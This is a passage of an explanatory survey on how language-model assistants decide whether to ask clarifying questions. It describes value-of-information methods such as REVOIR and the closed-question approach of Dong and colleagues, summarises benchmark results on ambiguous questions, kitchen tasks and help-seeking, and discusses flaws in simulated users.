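Before language models could do this well, Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, estimated the sum with smaller neural networks. They used StackExchange, a group of forums where people post technical problems and others ask for missing details, such as which version of Ubuntu the poster uses. They collected 77,097 posts, each with a question that someone had asked and the information the poster then supplied.

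For a new post p, their program finds the ten most similar posts. It treats the questions under those posts as possible questions, and the authors' responses as possible replies. The value of a question q is

value(q) = Σ_r P(r | p, q) U(p + r)

where U(p + r) is the utility of the post once the author has added reply r.

One network predicts roughly what a reply to q would look like. P is then high for replies that resemble the prediction and that answered a similar question. P is a similarity score, so its values need not add up to one. A second network computes U. It was trained to distinguish a post's own reply from nine replies taken from other posts, so U measures whether the information fits the post, not how much it helps anyone solve the problem. The formula also leaves out the cost of asking and the value of acting without a reply, so it can rank questions but cannot determine whether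 to ask one.

Ten experts in system administration, working in pairs, judged the possible questions for 500 posts. The program's first choice matched at least one expert's favourite for 27.7% of posts, compared with 25.2% for a network that had the same information but scored questions directly, and 17.5% for random choice. The ten possible questions for each post always included the one that someone had actually asked. When Rao and Daumé removed that question, the differences between their neural models were no longer statistically significant, so there is little evidence that the sum improved the ranking.

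### From a request to a decision

The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built, REVOIR, uses a language model for every part of the calculation. Suppose a user asks, "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" Edmund Gwenn played him in 1947 and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake, and the user has not said which film she means. The assistant proceeds as follows:

1. The language model writes up to five intents, which are things the user might mean.
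2. It scores each intent from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing each score by the total gives the weights w₁ to w₅, which serve as the belief.
3. It writes five questions that the assistant could ask.
4. For each question, it plays a user with each intent in turn and writes one reply. Five questions and five intents give 25 replies.
5. It adds each simulated reply to the conversation and updates the belief.
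6. It writes the answer that it would give under the updated belief and scores this answer from 0 to 1 against each intent. The weighted average is the expected utility after that reply.
7. It averages the results for each question and subtracts the costs of the messages.
8. If the best question has a higher value than answering now, the assistant asks it. Otherwise, it answers.

Let r_n be the reply simulated for intent n, b_n the belief after that reply, and G(b_n) the expected utility of the answer the assistant would then give. The estimate for a question q is

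V_ask(q) = Σ_n w_n [G(b_n) − C(r_n)] − C(q)

where C is the cost of a message to the user. The weights replace the reply probabilities. If two intents lead to the same reply, its probability is the sum of their weights.

Suppose the assistant gives the 1947 film a weight of 0.6 and the remake 0.4. Answering "Edmund Gwenn" has an expected score of 0.6. If the assistant first asks which film she means, it can give the right answer in both cases and score 1, so the question adds 0.4 to the expected score before any penalty for asking.

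The user sets the penalties by saying how many words she is willing to read and write per message. Messages within her budget carry no penalty. Beyond it, the penalty rises steadily and reaches 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the budget. A short question therefore carries no penalty, however many she has already answered. In the Waterloo models of bother, by contrast, the penalty increases with each further question.

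Step 5 does not strictly apply Bayes' rule. In the question-answering experiment, the language model scores every intent from scratch. If a reply gives no information about which film the user means, and both intents get a neutral score of 5, their weights change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5. The average of the updated beliefs can therefore differ from the present belief, whereas the two must be equal if the belief and the reply model agree. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues could have used the probabilities that a language model assigns to words, but they point out that typos and text length often distort these.

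### Acting first and being corrected

An assistant can also learn by making a mistake. If it answers "Edmund Gwenn" and the user meant the remake, she can say so, and it can try again. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore add the value of a possible correction to the value of acting:

V_act = expected utility of the first action + expected utility gained after a correction − expected cost of the correction

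Let c be the amount a question subtracts from the score, and k the amount a correction subtracts. Asking first scores 1 − c, because the user always has to answer. Acting first scores 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − k) = 1 − 0.4k, because the user has to correct the assistant only 40% of the time. If a question and a correction subtract the same amount, the assistant should act first.

This depends on mistakes being easy to undo. If the assistant deletes the wrong files, a correction comes too late, and the value of acting first falls back to 0.6. The brigade's case is in between, because it can turn around but loses time.

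To save computation, the assistant estimates the probability of a correction as one minus the largest weight, instead of simulating whether the user would accept each answer. This correctly gives 0.4 for the two films, but with five equally likely intents it gives 0.8, even for an answer that covers all five. Suppose an answer half satisfies each of the five intents, and a correction with no penalty would lead to a perfect one. The estimated value of acting is then 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.3, although no answer can score more than 1. Such errors make the assistant act too often.

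### Ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested the method on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions with a known answer for each possible meaning. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, played the user. It had access to the intended meaning and answered the assistant's questions. It also scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

The main comparisons were with:

- ReAct, a common way of prompting in which the model writes a line of reasoning and then chooses to ask or answer;
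- an assistant that asks until its uncertainty is low enough;
- an information-gain variant of REVOIR, which replaces the expected score of the answer with the certainty of the belief but still subtracts the cost of messages.

The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. With a small budget, the user can read 100 words and write 50 per message without penalty. A large budget allows four times as many words for each.

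| Method | Questions if the first answer is final | Score | Questions and corrections if the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Information gain, small budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, large budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
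| REVOIR, small budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, large budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Rephrase the known right answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

The differences in score are small, and REVOIR's clearest advantage is that it asks fewer questions. With a small budget, it scored about as well as ReAct while asking half as many questions. When the first answer was final, it beat the information-gain variant at all seven budgets tested and never asked more questions, because information gain also rewards questions that would not change the answer.

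With GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model, the information-gain variant and the uncertainty rule scored close to REVOIR when the first answer was final, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

With Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the best of 20 ReAct attempts gave the highest score, 0.564, when the first answer was final. This used about 74,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per conversation, compared with 21,500 for REVOIR with a large budget.

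When the user could correct answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions at every budget. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that it was the only method to need fewer clarifications (questions plus corrections). This holds at the larger budgets, but at the smallest the total rose from 1.9 to 2.2. The formula's tendency to overvalue acting may also explain part of the fall in questions.

The experiment's scoring also had a weakness, because the judge did not penalise long answers that covered several meanings. Listing every possible answer could therefore score better than asking, even if the user wanted only one name. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, did best when it reasoned first and then answered without asking a question. Asked about *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four different versions.

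### A cook who asks two questions

The second experiment used ADAPT, a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. The assistant makes breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and its score is the percentage of those preferences it satisfies. All the assistants in the next table used Llama-3.1-70B. The fine-tuned assistant was trained on this task with ReflectionDPO, the method published with the benchmark. "New users" are those whose preferences appeared in neither the training data nor the examples.

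| Method | Known users: preferences satisfied | Questions | New users: preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 0 | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 2.3 | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 44.1% | 9.8 | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 22.2 | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 2.0 | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 2.1 | 56.0% | 2.0 |
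| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned assistant. The figure for new users is fairer because, for known users, the examples in REVOIR's prompt included the tested user's own profile.

These results also depend on how the assistant represents its belief. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each preference. Another version assigns weights to complete sets of preferences, and without examples it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct. Both versions use the same calculation to decide when to ask, so the calculation alone does not explain REVOIR's lead.

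The assistant may also have stopped too soon. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference scores 1. Twenty more questions would have been worthwhile if they had satisfied one more percentage point of preferences, and seven to ten points were left to gain. One-step lookahead could explain this, since it misses questions that are useful only in combination. But the assistant that always asked did no better after 22 questions, so asking more may not help unless the questions improve.

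### Users who do not pay attention

The simulated users in both experiments answered whatever they could. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested an inattentive user, who gave a dismissive reply such as "Just go with your best guess" to 20% of clarifying questions. REVOIR's user model did not account for such replies, but REVOIR still had the highest score with both Llama models when the first answer was final. When the user could correct the first answer, REVOIR with the smaller Llama model scored within 0.004 of the information-gain variant and asked about half as many questions.

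They then raised the rate of dismissive replies to as high as 90% for the smaller model. The scores of REVOIR and the information-gain variant held up, while those of the ReAct assistants fell. This shows that the method can cope with replies that contain no information, but the experiment doesn't test wrong replies, which do more harm because the assistant treats them as true. A dismissive reply such as "Just go with your best guess" is also easy to recognise as uninformative.

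### Closed questions and tuned thresholds

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the problem by allowing only yes/no and multiple-choice questions. The possible replies then form a short list again, and only the conversation is still free text. At each turn, a language model writes out probabilities for what the user might want or have. For each possibility, it predicts the reply to each question. The agent feeds each hypothetical reply back to the model to get new probabilities. It then asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a net value above zero.

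They tested this on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash:

- guessing one of 100 animals, where a right answer earns 1 point;
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, where a right answer earns 10;
- predicting which of three flights a user prefers, after seeing five of her earlier choices;
- shopping online from a request with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt".

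Two conversations show how the stakes affect the number of questions the agent asks. In the diagnosis, the model was 90% confident in the wrong disease after nine questions, and a rule that stops at 90% confidence would have given that diagnosis. The agent valued another question at 0.70 points, far above the 0.05-point penalty for asking, so it continued and had the right disease after 13 questions. In the animal game, the model was only 55% confident after eight questions, but another question was worth no more than the penalty, so the agent stopped and guessed correctly. The confidence rule continued to question 17 and gave the same answer.

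The reduction in questions was clearest in the flight task. With GPT-4.1, the agent asked 1.5 questions on average and earned the same reward as one that always asked four.

Dong and colleagues also varied the cost of a question in the animal and disease tasks, using Gemini-2.5-Flash. For each cost, they tried nine settings and compared their method with the best of several simpler rules.

| Cost per question | Best simple rule | Its score | Value-of-information agent |
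|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask 5 questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The method did best at the three lower costs without any tuning. At the two higher costs, it did worse than the best simple rule, and at 0.20 it also did worse than an agent that never asks. An agent with correct estimates could not do worse on average than one that never asks, so the method must have overestimated the value of its questions.

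Dong and colleagues say that their method matched or beat the best tuned rule in 18 of 20 conditions. In their tables, a simple rule is ahead in at least five, although three of those margins are small. The same model scored 5.01 in the comparison above but 4.05 in the main results, on the same task and at the same cost. Dong and colleagues do not explain this gap, which is as large as several of the differences between methods.

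The method relies on the model's stated probabilities, which Dong and colleagues found reasonably well calibrated for animals and less so for diseases.

### Whether models weigh asking without being told how

REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues both use a fixed rule outside the language model to make the final comparison between the benefit of asking and its drawbacks. Designers wouldn't need such a rule if models already made this comparison.

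You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, tested this with 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A model could answer by itself or hand the question to an expert with a stated accuracy. A right answer earned 1 point from either source, and consulting the expert incurred a fee and a charge for waiting. This is a transfer of control, so the rule is simple. With z for the model's confidence in its own answer and a for the expert's accuracy, the model should consult when

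a − fee − waiting charge > z

When the penalty for waiting was 1.5 points, a model that consulted the expert scored at most −0.5, even if the expert was right. Answering wrongly on its own scored 0, so consulting was always a mistake. In the main experiment, seven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, all with their reasoning mode switched off, consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of these trials.

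The models asked more often when they were less confident, but they hardly responded to anything else in the rule. With no charges, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased consultations by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. Adding a small waiting charge made four of the models consult more, by 12 to 14 points.

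Larger models also have this problem. You et al. ran a shorter test on 46 models from nine developers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. At the highest charge, 28 of the 46 clearly consulted the expert more than 5% of the time, and 16 did so more than half the time. These counts alone do not show which models did well, and the way models had to respond also varied.

The difficulty seems to lie in combining the numbers. In a separate test without quiz questions, the seven models identified the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. Given accuracies and a cost, they picked the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. When You and colleagues supplied both expected scores, they did so 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. But when three of the models answered science questions, adding a table of expected scores to the prompt made their own answers less accurate.

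Applying the rule outside the model avoids that side effect. You et al. did this for eight models that could consult a larger one on trivia questions. The rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices, with the same answers available. It worked as well with one accuracy figure per model as with a separate confidence for every question. Fine-tuning cut the points lost to bad choices by 59% to 87%, but the models then chose less consistently between offers with the same expected score.

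Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the opposite fault in models that reason before they respond. They ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, the model asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that these models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider what the user meant.

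The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. You et al. gave models clear questions and access to an expert who might know the answers, while Nguyen-Hien et al. used unclear questions that only the user could clarify. In both cases, how often the models asked was a poor guide to the value of asking.

### Errors from a small sample

REVOIR's estimate in the first experiment uses five intents, five questions and one reply per intent. If the user means the 1973 television version of *Miracle on 34th Street* and the language model did not list it, that intent has a weight of zero, so no question about it can seem worthwhile unless the model adds it to the list later.

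Choosing the best of several rough estimates also makes asking look better than it is. Suppose the brigade's agent considers five worthless questions, and its estimate of each one's value has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two minutes. The highest estimate will average about 2.3 minutes, so a two-minute call will often seem worth making. REVOIR compared five questions in the first experiment but wrote only one answer for each belief, so this bias favoured asking.

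Writing only one answer is also risky, because it may score well below the best possible answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a limit on the average loss from considering only a few candidates. If each candidate has a 70% chance of scoring within 0.05 of the best possible answer, picking the best of five loses at most about 0.05 on average. With one candidate, the limit is 0.34. They kept the number of intents and questions fixed in the first experiment, so it did not test how much a larger sample would help.

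### One model as user and judge

The language model that writes REVOIR's answers also simulates the user and scores the answers during planning. If the model has wrongly learned that Attenborough starred in the 1947 film, it will write that answer and give it the highest score. Taking more samples would not correct this, because the same false information affects them all. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used one model in every role to compare methods fairly, so the size of this error is unknown.

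In the first experiment, a different model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the final scores, so REVOIR did not score its own output. But GPT-4o-mini also served as the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked it against nine people from their university, who read finished conversations.

- They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases about whether an answer was satisfactory.
- Of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, people also rejected only eight.
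- When people preferred one of two answers, the judge's scores agreed with them in 41 of 57 cases.

The simulated user therefore asked for corrections that many people would not have bothered to make. The check was small, and the people in it were imagining themselves as the user rather than waiting for an answer they needed.

### Simulated users who answer too readily

Simulated users are seldom busy, confused or annoyed. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), assistants succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real customers but in up to 77.8% with simulated ones, who volunteered all the relevant information and cooperated even when the assistant made mistakes. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), conversations with simulated and real users were similar in length, but the simulated users were polite in 39.2% of their messages and the real ones in 19.9%. *Quantifying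 the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several other papers that found simulated users too predictable and cooperative.

An agent that plans with replies like these will overvalue asking. The brigade's agent would expect a four-minute call to save a net two minutes. But if a real person answers only half of all calls, regardless of the bridge's state, the call loses one minute on average.

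Simulated corrections can cause the opposite error. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations in which an assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's opinion, and had language models write the user's next message. After an endorsement, one GPT-based simulator was much better than real users at objecting to mistakes. It disputed 58% of the positions judged incorrect and 16% of those judged correct, while real users who replied disputed 12% and 7%.

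An assistant that relies on such corrections will act too soon. In the film example, acting first scores 1 if corrections carry no penalty and the user always corrects a wrong answer. If she corrects only half of the wrong answers, it scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and asking first is better whenever the question lowers the score by less than 0.2. Simulators also differ. Another GPT-based simulator and two Claude-based ones came close to real users in how much their pushback depended on whether the assistant agreed with them, so Huang recommends measuring this dependence for each simulator.

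Designers can make simulated users more varied. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) tests how well language models clarify software requirements, and bases its simulated users on records of real developers. Some of the simulated users are vague, some are fussy experts, and some change their minds. But each one answers from a complete document of the correct requirements, while a real developer may not have decided what she wants until someone asks.
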